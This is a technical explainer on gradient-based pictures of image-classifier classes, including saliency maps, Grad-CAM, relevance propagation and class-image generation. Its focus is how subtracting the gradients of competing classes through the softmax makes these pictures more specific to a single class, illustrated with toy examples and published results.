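# Gradient-based pictures of a single class: methods that subtract competing classes, and tests of their specificity

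## How gradients are turned into pictures of a class

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as zebra, teapot or bullmastiff. Researchers who want to see what a network associates with a class can generate an image from scratch or mark the parts of a given photo that matter to the class. Many of these pictures start from gradients, which measure how much the score of a class changes when a pixel changes slightly. A picture made for one class often shows features that several classes share, and some methods try to remove those features by subtracting, suppressing or projecting out the gradients of the competing classes.

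### Logits, probabilities and gradients

To the network a photo is a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Layer after layer of simple units transforms this list, and the last layer gives one raw score per class. That score is the class's logit, and the symbol $y_c$ stands for the logit of class $c$. The class with the highest logit is the network's prediction. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

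$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

Suppose a network with only three classes gives a photo the logits 5 for bullmastiff, 4 for boxer and 0 for teapot. The softmax probabilities are then about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. If only the boxer logit changed, dropping to 2, the bullmastiff probability would rise to about 0.95 while its logit stayed at 5. *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017) describes logits as the evidence for each class and probabilities as the likelihood of each class given that evidence.

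The target class is the class that the picture should depict, and its rivals are the classes that compete with it for the prediction. The gradient of the target logit with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_I y_c$, has one entry for every number in the image $I$. A positive entry means that raising that pixel value slightly would raise the logit, and a negative entry means that it would lower the logit. Backpropagation computes all these entries at once by applying the chain rule from the last layer back to the first. Training uses the same algorithm to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed. The backward pass can also stop at a layer inside the network, which gives the gradient with respect to that layer's activations (the outputs of its units).

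### An image from nothing and a map over a photo

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used this gradient for both kinds of picture in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their network had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photos.

The first kind is the generated class image. Erhan and colleagues had earlier searched for inputs that excite a chosen unit in networks trained without labels. With a labelled network the choice of unit is easy, since each class has its own output. Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image

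$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; \big( y_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2 \big)$$

in which the second term is a penalty on large pixel values and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The search is gradient ascent. It starts from an image of zeros, computes the gradient, takes a small step of size $\eta$, and repeats:

$$I \leftarrow I + \eta \,\big(\nabla_I y_c(I) - 2\lambda I\big)$$

The network had been trained on photos with the average training image subtracted, so Simonyan and colleagues added that average back at the end. They maximised the class's logit rather than its softmax probability, because an optimiser can also raise the probability by lowering the other classes' scores. The procedure finds only a local optimum. The resulting images do not look like photographs, and several aspects of a class's appearance occur together in one image. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting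 and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe images made with this kind of penalty as mostly grey, with a few edges and colour patterns in strategic places.

The second kind, the saliency map, belongs to one particular photo $I_0$. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear classifier, where $y_c = w_c^\top I + b_c$ and the size of each weight in $w_c$ tells directly how much the corresponding pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the entries of the gradient at $I_0$. The map gives the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ the value

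$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|_{I = I_0}$$

where $k$ runs over the colour channels. One backward pass is enough. High values mark the pixels that need the least change to move the logit the most. The absolute value throws away the direction, so a pixel whose brightening would lower the logit shows up as strongly as one whose brightening would raise it.

Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they used the maps to help draw boxes around objects. Since a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, they also used colour to find the rest. They took the colours of the brightest pixels in the map as a sample of the object and those of the dim pixels as a sample of the background. A segmentation program used these samples to separate object from background, and they drew the box around the largest connected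 piece of object. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per photo, their method failed on 46.4% of the test photos. The winner, which unlike theirs was trained on marked object positions, failed on 29.9%. The maps, combined with colour, can therefore roughly locate a dog, but this does not show that they identify the features that make it a bullmastiff.

A gradient also leaves out part of what people usually want from an explanation. Montavon and colleagues point out that it accounts for changes in the score rather than the score itself, so it shows what would make an image more or less a car rather than what makes it a car. A wheel may contribute a lot to the car logit and still have a small gradient if the logit has levelled off and a slightly clearer wheel would add nothing. A common fix is to multiply each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value, so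 that a pixel scores high only if something is present there and the class score is sensitive to it.

### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Maps of raw pixel gradients are detailed but noisy. The most widely used alternative, the class activation map, is computed further up in the network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A class activation map is a weighted sum of these feature maps. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on these methods and found that most of them differ in how they choose the weights, which layer they use and how they evaluate the result.

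Grad-CAM takes the weights from gradients. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, set out the procedure as follows.

1. Run the photo through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Send the gradient of the target logit back to that layer. This gives $\partial y_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average these gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map, which leaves one weight per map: $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$.
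4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the maps together.
5. Set every negative cell of the sum to zero. The result is $L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\big)$, and ReLU is the name of the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

In an example with two feature maps, the first has the value 4 in its upper left cell and an average gradient of 0.5, and the second has the value 3 in its lower right cell and an average gradient of −1. All other cells are zero. The weighted sum is 2 in the upper left and −3 in the lower right, and step 5 keeps only the 2. For the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the finished map has 14 by 14 cells, and software then stretches it over the photo.

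They added step 5 because they thought negative regions probably belonged to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without it. But the step removes only regions that lower the target logit. A region that raises the target logit stays in the map at full strength, even if it raises another class's logit more.

The original class activation mapping took its weights from the network's last layer, so it worked for only one type of architecture. Grad-CAM does not have this restriction. Researchers have since applied it to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, by arranging the patch activations of a late layer into a grid. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) still counts Grad-CAM as a standard baseline but says that the averaging in step 3 gives coarse maps that miss small or low-contrast features. This matters for closely related classes,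 because the details that separate them may be small.

Relevance propagation divides the target class's score among the pixels. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) set the relevance at the output equal to that score and pass it back layer by layer. Each unit $k$ splits its relevance $R_k$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed on the forward pass. Unit $i$, with activation $a_i$ and connection weight $w_{ik}$, receives $R_k \, a_i w_{ik} / \sum_h a_h w_{hk}$. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. An input whose contribution has the opposite sign to the sum receives a share with the opposite sign to $R_k$. A unit's own relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the layer above, and the total stays the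 same from layer to layer, which Montavon and colleagues compare to current in an electrical circuit. The formula breaks down when the denominator is near zero, so in practice a small constant is added to it, one of several variant rules that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists. In networks built from ReLU units, the method amounts to multiplying each pixel by its gradient, according to Wang and Wang (2022) in *Why Not Other Classes?*.

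### Why two classes can have nearly the same picture

All of these methods start from one logit. Suppose the target class is one breed of dog and its strongest rival is another. Both breeds have fur, ears and a snout, and people photograph both on lawns and sofas. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), a summary of one team's entry for the dog-breed task of the 2012 ImageNet challenge, uses huskies to illustrate how similar some breeds are. If the network relies on these shared features for both classes, they raise both logits, and pictures made from either logit will show them.

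The structure of the network makes this likely. As Wang and Wang stress, a classifier consists of a deep part that serves all classes in common, followed by a single linear layer in which the classes first part ways. Write $z$ for the output of the deep part and $w_c$ for the weights that turn it into the logit of class $c$. The pixel gradient is then

$$\nabla_I y_c = J^\top w_c, \qquad J = \frac{\partial z}{\partial I}$$

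and $J$ is the same matrix for every class. Two gradients on the same photo differ only through $w_c$. Where the weights of two classes point in nearly the same direction, the gradients usually will too. *Finer-CAM* (2025), which measures the similarity of classifier weights between classes, draws the corresponding conclusion for class activation maps: they pick up every cue that raises the target logit, including regions that are just as good evidence for a similar class.

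In a photo of an albatross that Wang and Wang use, the network gave a probability of 0.731 to northern fulmar and 0.221 to black-footed albatross, and the Grad-CAM maps for both classes covered the bird. They had left out step 5, so the maps also had negative regions. Blurring the regions that were negative for albatross lowered the probability of that class to below 0.05, when it should have raised it or left it unchanged. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the comparison on other bird photos and found that the plain maps for the two leading classes differed mostly in intensity.

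Selvaraju and colleagues presented Grad-CAM as highly class-discriminative, and their example supports this. In a photo of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. The two animals are in different places, so different cells of the feature maps respond to them. Position doesn't help in this way when two breed names compete for a single dog. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared maps for the two leading classes on photos with one label each, and found that Grad-CAM often highlighted nearly the same regions for both.

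Similar maps can have different causes. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied relevance propagation to a photo of a zebra and an elephant, and the map for each class showed both animals. This seems to be a weakness of the method, since an elephant is poor evidence for a zebra. The albatross map, by contrast, may well be accurate. If the bird's body raises the albatross logit, a faithful map of that logit has to include the body, regardless of how the body affects the fulmar logit. Williamson and colleagues make the general point that a positive gradient reveals support for a class, but not necessarily specificity to it.

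### Raising a class, and raising it above the others

The features that raise a class's logit most can differ from those that raise it above the logits of other classes. In an invented example, a linear classifier has three inputs: the amount of fur, ear and heavy jowl in the photo. The gradient of the bullmastiff logit is (5, 4, 2) and that of the boxer logit is (5, 4, 0). A saliency map for either class is brightest on the fur and next brightest on the ears, and the jowls come last in the bullmastiff map. But one more unit of fur adds 5 to both logits and one more unit of ear adds 4 to both, so neither changes the gap between them. Only the jowl input, which affects the bullmastiff logit least, separates the two breeds, with each extra unit widening the gap by 2.

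The distinction is older than neural networks. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) adopts two terms from the study of explanation. When someone wants to know why P happened rather than Q, P is the fact and Q, the outcome they expected instead, is the foil. Wang and Wang argue that people who want a classification explained usually have a foil in mind even when they do not mention it, so a map of a single logit does not give them what they wanted.

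The explanation also depends on the foil. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, contrast a plain map for "bullmastiff", which highlights the dog's face, with a map for "bullmastiff rather than boxer", which highlights the heavy jowls. They add a hypothetical case with a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. The whole bird distinguishes it from a fox, but a flamingo has much the same colour and body shape, so the relevant difference is that the spoonbill's neck lacks the S-shaped curve.

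## What the softmax gradient subtracts

In the examples so far, a person had to name the foil. The softmax makes every other class a foil, because a class's probability rises only if its logit increases relative to the others. The gradient of the probability therefore subtracts the gradients of the other classes' logits, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities.

### The gradient of a log-probability

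The calculation is easiest with the logarithm of the probability, because the logarithm turns the softmax's division into a subtraction:

$$\log p_c = y_c - \log \sum_k e^{y_k}$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the last term is $\sum_k e^{y_k} \nabla_I y_k$ divided by $\sum_k e^{y_k}$. Each ratio of an exponential to the sum is a softmax probability, which gives

$$\nabla_I \log p_c = \nabla_I y_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla_I y_k$$

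The subtracted sum is the probability-weighted average of all the classes' gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derive the same expression with the opposite sign for the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *ECSEL*, interpret an equivalent formula to mean that a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's score exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on all the classes' scores.

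The average includes the target class itself, with weight $p_c$. Collecting the two target terms leaves

$$\nabla_I \log p_c = (1 - p_c)\Big( \nabla_I y_c - \sum_{j \neq c} \frac{p_j}{1 - p_c}\, \nabla_I y_j \Big)$$

The expression in brackets is a contrastive gradient, meaning the gradient of the target logit minus a weighted average of the gradients of the rival logits. The weight on rival $j$, $p_j/(1-p_c)$, is the probability that class $j$ would get if the target class were removed. A rival whose logit is one unit higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight.

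A toy classifier with three inputs and three classes makes this concrete:

$$y_A = 2x_1 + 3x_2, \qquad y_B = 3x_2 + 2x_3, \qquad y_C = x_3$$

Input $x_1$ contributes only to the logit of A, $x_2$ contributes equally to those of A and B, and $x_3$ contributes to that of B and half as much to that of C. At $x = (1, 1, 0)$ the logits are 5, 3 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The raw gradient for A is (2, 3, 0), so its largest component is for the shared input $x_2$. Adding one unit to $x_2$ raises the logit of A from 5 to 8, but it raises the logit of B by the same amount, so the probability of A rises only from 0.876 to 0.881. Adding one unit to $x_1$ instead raises the logit of A only to 7, but the probability rises to 0.981.

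The softmax weights here are 0.953 for B and 0.047 for C, and the contrastive gradient is

$$(2, 3, 0) - 0.953\,(0, 3, 2) - 0.047\,(0, 0, 1) \approx (2,\ 0.14,\ -1.95)$$

The shared input, $x_2$, has almost disappeared from the gradient. A little of it remains because $x_2$ still separates A from C. The third entry is new because $x_3$ has no effect on the logit of A, but increasing it would raise the logits of both competing classes. If a map shows absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps do, $x_3$ looks almost as important to A as $x_1$, although increasing $x_3$ would make A less probable. If the map multiplies the gradient by the input, $x_3$ drops out because its value in this input is zero.

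### Same direction, different length

Two other quantities have gradients that point the same way. One is the probability itself, whose gradient is $p_c$ times that of its logarithm. The other is the logarithm of the odds, $\log \frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, which equals the target logit minus the log-sum-exp of the rivals:

$$\log \frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = y_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{y_j}$$

Writing $d$ for the contrastive gradient with softmax weights, the three results are

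$$\nabla_I \log \tfrac{p_c}{1-p_c} = d, \qquad \nabla_I \log p_c = (1-p_c)\,d, \qquad \nabla_I p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\,d$$

In the toy example, the three factors are 1, 0.124 and 0.109. The choice of factor doesn't affect how a single saliency map looks, provided the software rescales the map to a fixed range before displaying it.

When the network is nearly certain, the gradient of the log-probability is much shorter than $d$. At a probability of 0.999, it is a thousandth as long. Srinivas and Fleuret note that noise can easily swamp gradients this small. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the same effect in language models, where researchers use gradients to trace an output back to the training documents that influenced it. At the logits, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks with the factor $1-p$, while the log-odds gradient does not.

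Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities over logits but make an exception for Grad-CAM because of these vanishing gradients. The exception looks unnecessary where log-odds are available, since they keep the subtraction and their gradients do not vanish. Lerma and Lucas also tried log-probabilities. In their Grad-CAM example, the result was barely distinguishable from the one made with probabilities, as expected from the formulas. The difference was visible for RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that sums gradients over a series of images from a baseline to the photo. The factor between the two gradients changes from image to image, so it alters the sum.

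### Three choices of rival weights

The weights do not have to come from the softmax. Equal weights subtract the plain average of the rival gradients. Putting all the weight on the strongest rival gives the gradient of the margin, the target logit minus the highest rival logit. Wang and Wang settled on softmax weights for their maps, and Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, tried all three in class activation maps. With only two classes the three choices coincide. For class A of the toy classifier they differ:

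| Gradient | Weight on B | Weight on C | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Strongest rival | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Softmax weights | 0.953 | 0.047 | 2 | 0.14 | −1.95 |

Equal weights leave half of the shared input in place, because C counts as much as B even though C has a much lower probability. This gets worse as classes are added. With 1,000 classes, the closest rival has a weight of 1/999, so subtracting its gradient changes almost nothing. Eriksson and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps made with equal weights looked extremely similar to the plain ones, even on a bird dataset with only 200 species.

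The margin removes everything the target shares with its strongest rival but does not account for any other class. If two rivals are nearly tied for strongest, a tiny change to the image can swap their order, and the subtracted gradient then changes abruptly. Softmax weights change smoothly, from nearly all the weight on one clearly strongest rival to an equal split when two are tied.

Eriksson and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Wang and Wang that compares the choices by their effect on nine ImageNet networks. They moved every pixel value by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the sign of each gradient. The raw and equal-weight gradients raised the target logit, while the strongest-rival and softmax gradients raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy. Most of this follows from calculus, since for small steps the raw gradient is the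 direction that raises the logit and the softmax-weighted gradient is the direction that raises the probability. The informative result is that the equal-weight gradient behaved like the raw gradient, which subtracts nothing.

### Adding the same function to every logit

There is a more basic objection to the raw gradient than that it shows shared features. Take any function $g$ of the image and add it to every logit. Each exponential in the softmax gains the same factor $e^{g(I)}$, which cancels, so every prediction on every image stays as it was. This is shift invariance. The raw gradient of the target logit, however, becomes $\nabla_I y_c + \nabla_I g$. A contrastive gradient with rival weights $w_j$ changes by

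$$\nabla_I g - \sum_{j \neq c} w_j \nabla_I g = 0$$

because the weights sum to one, and this holds for all three choices in the table.

Adding $-3x_2$ to each logit of the toy classifier changes the raw gradient for A from (2, 3, 0) to (2, 0, 0), so the shared input no longer appears in it. Adding $10x_3$ instead gives (2, 3, 10), so the input that counts against A now looks like the best evidence for it. All three classifiers give the same probabilities for every input.

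Srinivas and Fleuret argue that if networks with identical predictions can have arbitrarily different logit gradients, the gradient of one logit need not reveal anything about how the network distinguishes classes. They call individual logits and their gradients "meaningless on their own" and advise practitioners to avoid tools that rely on them.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) applied the argument to VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. They summed the activations in the upper left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps made from the logits then highlighted the upper left corner whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps made from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not undo the edit, because the added term has no effect on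 the loss.

Adding one vector to the last-layer weights of every class also shifts all the logits equally, so the softmax doesn't change. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built two last layers that differ only by such a vector and applied relevance propagation to a mosaic of photos of different classes. The bighorn photo received 65.7% of the positive relevance for "bighorn" with one layer and 11.9% with the other. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove a similar result for HiResCAM, a kind of class activation map whose cells add up to the logit. Adding the same arbitrary map to the maps of all classes changes neither the predictions nor the differences between two classes' maps.

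These are deliberate constructions, and ordinary training probably doesn't produce large shifts of this kind in the last layer. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is $p_k - t_k$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the classes' weight vectors at its random initial value, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks it. Consistent with this, Piland and colleagues found that the equal-weight version of their method reproduces Grad-CAM on unaltered ImageNet networks. If the part common to all classes were large, subtracting the average would have changed the maps.

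Shift invariance also applies only to what all classes share. Dog breeds share fur but teapots do not have it, so a shift that removed fur's contribution from every breed's logit would also change the teapot logit. Subtracting competing classes removes fur only if most of the weight falls on other breeds, which does not happen when all classes are weighted equally.

A shift common to all classes leaves contrastive gradients exactly unchanged, but other manipulations can still alter them. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a very fine ripple to the loss, low but steep, barely changes the loss values but greatly changes the gradients. A network with slightly different predictions can therefore have a very different gradient.

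### What a single logit can still answer

If logit gradients can be anything, it is odd that in ordinary networks they so often trace the outline of the object. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by reading the classifier as a model of the images themselves. Suppose that $e^{y_c(I)}$ is proportional to how probable it is that a picture belongs to class $c$ and looks exactly like $I$. The softmax is then just Bayes' rule for getting from there to the probability of the class given the picture. If all classes are equally common, the logit gradient is the direction in which the image becomes more typical of its class:

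$$\nabla_I y_c = \nabla_I \log p(I \mid c)$$

Under the same interpretation, the probability-weighted average that the softmax gradient subtracts is $\nabla_I \log p(I)$, the direction that makes the image more typical of images in general.

This suggests a reason to use the logit without subtraction when the aim is to show what a typical bullmastiff looks like, rather than how it differs from a boxer. That picture should include fur and ears, which subtracting the boxer would remove. But the usual training loss rewards only correct classification. It does not require the logits to describe typical images, and how well they do so can vary between networks that classify about equally well.

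Srinivas and Fleuret tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, with an 18-layer network that was 78.0% accurate. They trained one version with an extra term that pushed the implied image model towards the real data, and a second with a term that pushed it away. The first version was 72.2% accurate and the second 74.9%. They then generated class images from each network's logits and had a separately trained classifier label them. It recognised the intended class in 59.5% of the images from the original network, 72.8% from the first version and 16.4% from the second. The second version therefore had much worse logit gradients than the first, although it was more accurate.

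Another test used the original network and replaced the pixels that a map marked as least relevant. Maps from the network pushed towards the data identified these pixels better than the original network's own logit gradients did. It seems that a logit gradient can carry information about what class members look like and still be a poor guide to how that particular network classifies images.

Benchmarks do not settle whether to use probabilities or logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that class activation maps did better with probabilities and that methods which add up gradients along a path did better with logits, while results for plain gradient methods were mixed. Logits gave stronger localisation for both plain gradient and path methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026),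 however, found that switching from probabilities to logits lowered the main score of its new path method in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Localisation is a poor test of the subtraction, since a map that covers the whole dog may locate it better than a map that shows only the jowls.

Logit gradients remain the more common choice in work on explanations, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026). Users may not know whether their method is explaining logits or probabilities. Wang and Wang note that classifiers in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, usually output logits, so a method designed to explain probabilities often explains logits instead. Selvaraju and colleagues defined Grad-CAM on logits, but Lerma and Lucas found that some programs compute it from probabilities. Two programs' Grad-CAM maps of the same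 photo can therefore differ in whether they subtract competing classes.

### Replacing the softmax instead of subtracting

Another way to deal with shift invariance is to change the output. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) adds a second output head to a trained network and passes its scores through a sigmoid, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which turns each score into a yes-or-no probability that doesn't depend on the other classes' scores. Unlike with softmax, adding the same amount to every score changes every probability.

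Their procedure has four steps.

1. Copy the part of the network that computes the logits, give the copy fresh weights, and freeze everything else.
2. Train the copy to answer yes or no for each class. Since each photo is a "yes" for one class and a "no" for all the others, the "yes" cases get extra weight, 999 to 1 on ImageNet.
3. Let the original softmax head predict the class, so that accuracy stays the same.
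4. Compute the class activation map from the new head's score for that class, and set negative feature-map weights to zero before adding up the feature maps.

Oh and Noh multiplied each photo by its map, so that mainly the highlighted regions remained, and measured how far the score of the predicted class fell. With Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the average drop shrank from 46.4% to 19.1% on bird species and from 29.5% to 3.7% on car models. The results were less consistent on VGG-16, where the drop for the original type of class activation map grew from 31.5% to 43.6% on the cars. On ImageNet, they measured the share of photos for which both the predicted class and the box drawn around the object were right. With Grad-CAM, this share rose from 37.0% to 44.7% on VGG-16 but fell slightly on the other two networks.

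Some of the gain comes from step 4 rather than from the sigmoid. When Oh and Noh kept the negative weights, the original type of map on ResNet-50 with the sigmoid got 39.8% of the ImageNet photos right, compared with 47.7% for the softmax head. When they set the negative weights to zero, it got 49.4%. They did not set the softmax head's negative weights to zero in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the sigmoid.

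To isolate the effect of the training loss, Gairola and colleagues trained single last layers on top of frozen networks, some with the usual softmax loss and some with yes-or-no losses. The yes-or-no layers put more of the positive relevance on the right object across several network types and explanation methods. They suspect the difference comes from the softmax loss's shift invariance. The softmax loss does not change when all scores rise by the same amount, while a yes-or-no loss penalises raising the scores of wrong classes.

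A sigmoid score is still the score of a single class, so its map can show shared features such as fur, just as a logit's map can. Training on photos of boxers labelled "no" for bullmastiff may make the bullmastiff score depend on the jowls instead, but neither the drop in score nor the position of the box measures how much it depends on them.

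## Generating an image of one class

A saliency map uses the gradient at one fixed image, and the gradient's length hardly affects the map. To generate a class image, an optimiser follows the gradient for hundreds or thousands of steps, and the gradient's length can affect the size of each step. Each step also changes the image used to compute the next gradient, so a slight bias towards features that the class shares with other classes can build up until those features fill the image.

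### The ascent loop

Later recipes keep the loop that Simonyan and colleagues used and vary its parts:

1. Choose a starting image, such as random noise or the average of many training photos.
2. Shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random.
3. Compute the objective, for example the target logit, and its gradient.
4. Move the image a small step along the gradient and apply an image prior, which is any rule that favours natural-looking images.
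5. Return to step 2 until the objective reaches a chosen level or a fixed number of steps has passed.

Methods add random transformations and priors because gradient ascent alone usually fails to produce a recognisable image. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows an image that CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labels "bell pepper" although people see only noise. Such noise tends to get the label only when every pixel is in exactly the right place, so a small shift weakens its effect, while a real edge or patch of colour survives.

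*Feature Visualization* gives an unusually exact procedure. At each of 2,560 steps, it pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by at most 5%, rotates it by at most 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. The image is optimised with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the size of its steps to recent gradients. Adam adjusts the strengths of the waves that make up the image rather than the pixels themselves, and these strengths are scaled so that fine-grained noise builds up more slowly.

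The simplest priors are penalties. If $R(I)$ is large for unnatural images, the step becomes

$$I \leftarrow I + \eta_1 \nabla_I(\text{objective}) - \eta_2 \nabla_I R(I)$$

A common choice for $R$ is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It suppresses noise but also discourages sharp edges. A much stronger prior is a generator network trained to turn a short code into a realistic image. The optimiser then adjusts the code, so it can reach only images that the generator can produce. In a version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the code has 4,096 numbers.

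Penalties and blurring improve local texture more than overall shape. An image made this way for "bell pepper" often has pieces of pepper scattered across it. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the network never learned the shape of a whole pepper, or whether adding another patch of shiny green skin is the easiest way to raise the score by changing pixels.

The stopping rule matters most for logits because they have no upper limit. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) describes a gradient-free search that drove one of CaffeNet's output units to 72.42. The highest value for any of 1,431,167 ImageNet photos was 40.55. An image with a value so far above the photos' exaggerates whatever excites the unit, and the degree of exaggeration depends partly on when the search ends.

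### Four objectives

The optimiser can climb the target's logit, its probability, the logarithm of its probability, or the target logit minus a weighted sum of rival logits. With $d$ again standing for the contrastive gradient with softmax weights, the gradients compare as follows:

| Objective | Gradient | Where the softmax makes it vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | $\nabla_I y_c$ | nowhere |
| Probability | $p_c(1-p_c)\,d$ | $p_c$ near 0 and near 1 |
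| Log-probability | $(1-p_c)\,d$ | $p_c$ near 1 |
| Logit minus rival logits | $\nabla_I y_c - \sum_{j\neq c} w_j \nabla_I y_j$ | nowhere |

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes assigns each a probability of 0.001 at the starting image. The factor in front of $d$ is then about 0.001 for the probability and 0.999 for the log-probability. Both factors shrink towards zero as the class's probability approaches 1. Plain gradient ascent is therefore slow at the start and the end when it maximises the probability, but only at the end when it maximises the log-probability.

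Slow progress at the end of the optimization may even help, because once the log-probability levels off, the prior dominates the remaining steps and can clean up the image. The logit never levels off in this way, so its gradient keeps opposing the prior until the two balance, and the result depends heavily on the prior's strength, which the user sets.

The toy classifier from the previous section shows what subtraction does to the image. Its logits were $y_A = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, $y_B = 3x_2 + 2x_3$ and $y_C = x_3$, so A and B share the input $x_2$. At $x = (0, 0, 0)$ all logits are zero and each class has a probability of one third. One step of length 1 from there gives:

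| Direction of the step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $y_A$ | $y_B$ | $p_A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit of A | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0 | 3.61 | 2.50 | 0.74 |
| A minus strongest rival (B) | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0.85 |
| A minus rivals, softmax weights | 0.69 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 2.92 | 0.51 | 0.89 |

The raw-logit step mostly increases the shared input, which raises B along with A. Subtracting B's gradient removes the shared input from the step and raises the probability of A from 0.74 to 0.85, but the logit of A reaches 1.41 instead of 3.61. The image is more specific to A but contains less evidence for it. Half of A's lead over B comes from raising A's logit, and the other half comes from lowering B's logit by making $x_3$ negative.

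B and C are tied at the starting point, so the choice of B as the strongest rival was arbitrary. B falls below C after the first step, and the next gradient of the margin subtracts C instead. C doesn't use $x_2$, so a second step of length 1 adds 0.80 of this shared input. That brings $y_A$ to 4.89 and $p_A$ to 0.985, compared with 7.21 and 0.90 after two raw-logit steps. An image made by explicit subtraction can therefore still contain features that the target shares with its closest rival, because those features separate the target from other classes.

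### Do probabilities fail, or only their optimisation?

Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the target class's probability and found the results "not visually prominent". They took this to confirm their worry that the optimiser would lower the scores of competing classes instead of raising the target's. But the gradient of the probability is also tiny while the target is improbable, so the images could have looked the same if the optimiser had simply made little progress.

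*Feature Visualization* also reports from experience that logits give better-looking images, and it suggests the second explanation, that the softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. It also describes a reformulation using the log-sum-exp of the logits, a trick from work on adversarial examples (images altered to fool a classifier), which seemed no better than the raw probability. This counts against the second explanation, because taking the logarithm removes the tiny factor in the gradient at the start of optimisation. If the comparison used Adam, that counts against it too, since Adam largely compensates for uniformly small gradients. However, the article gives no measurements for either observation.

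Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the class probability may have a poor reputation as an objective because its gradients are badly scaled, rather than because it includes other classes' logits. The log-probability had worked well in earlier work by Nguyen and others. Montavon and colleagues also use the log-probability, defining the prototype of a class as the image that maximises it minus a penalty on large pixel values.

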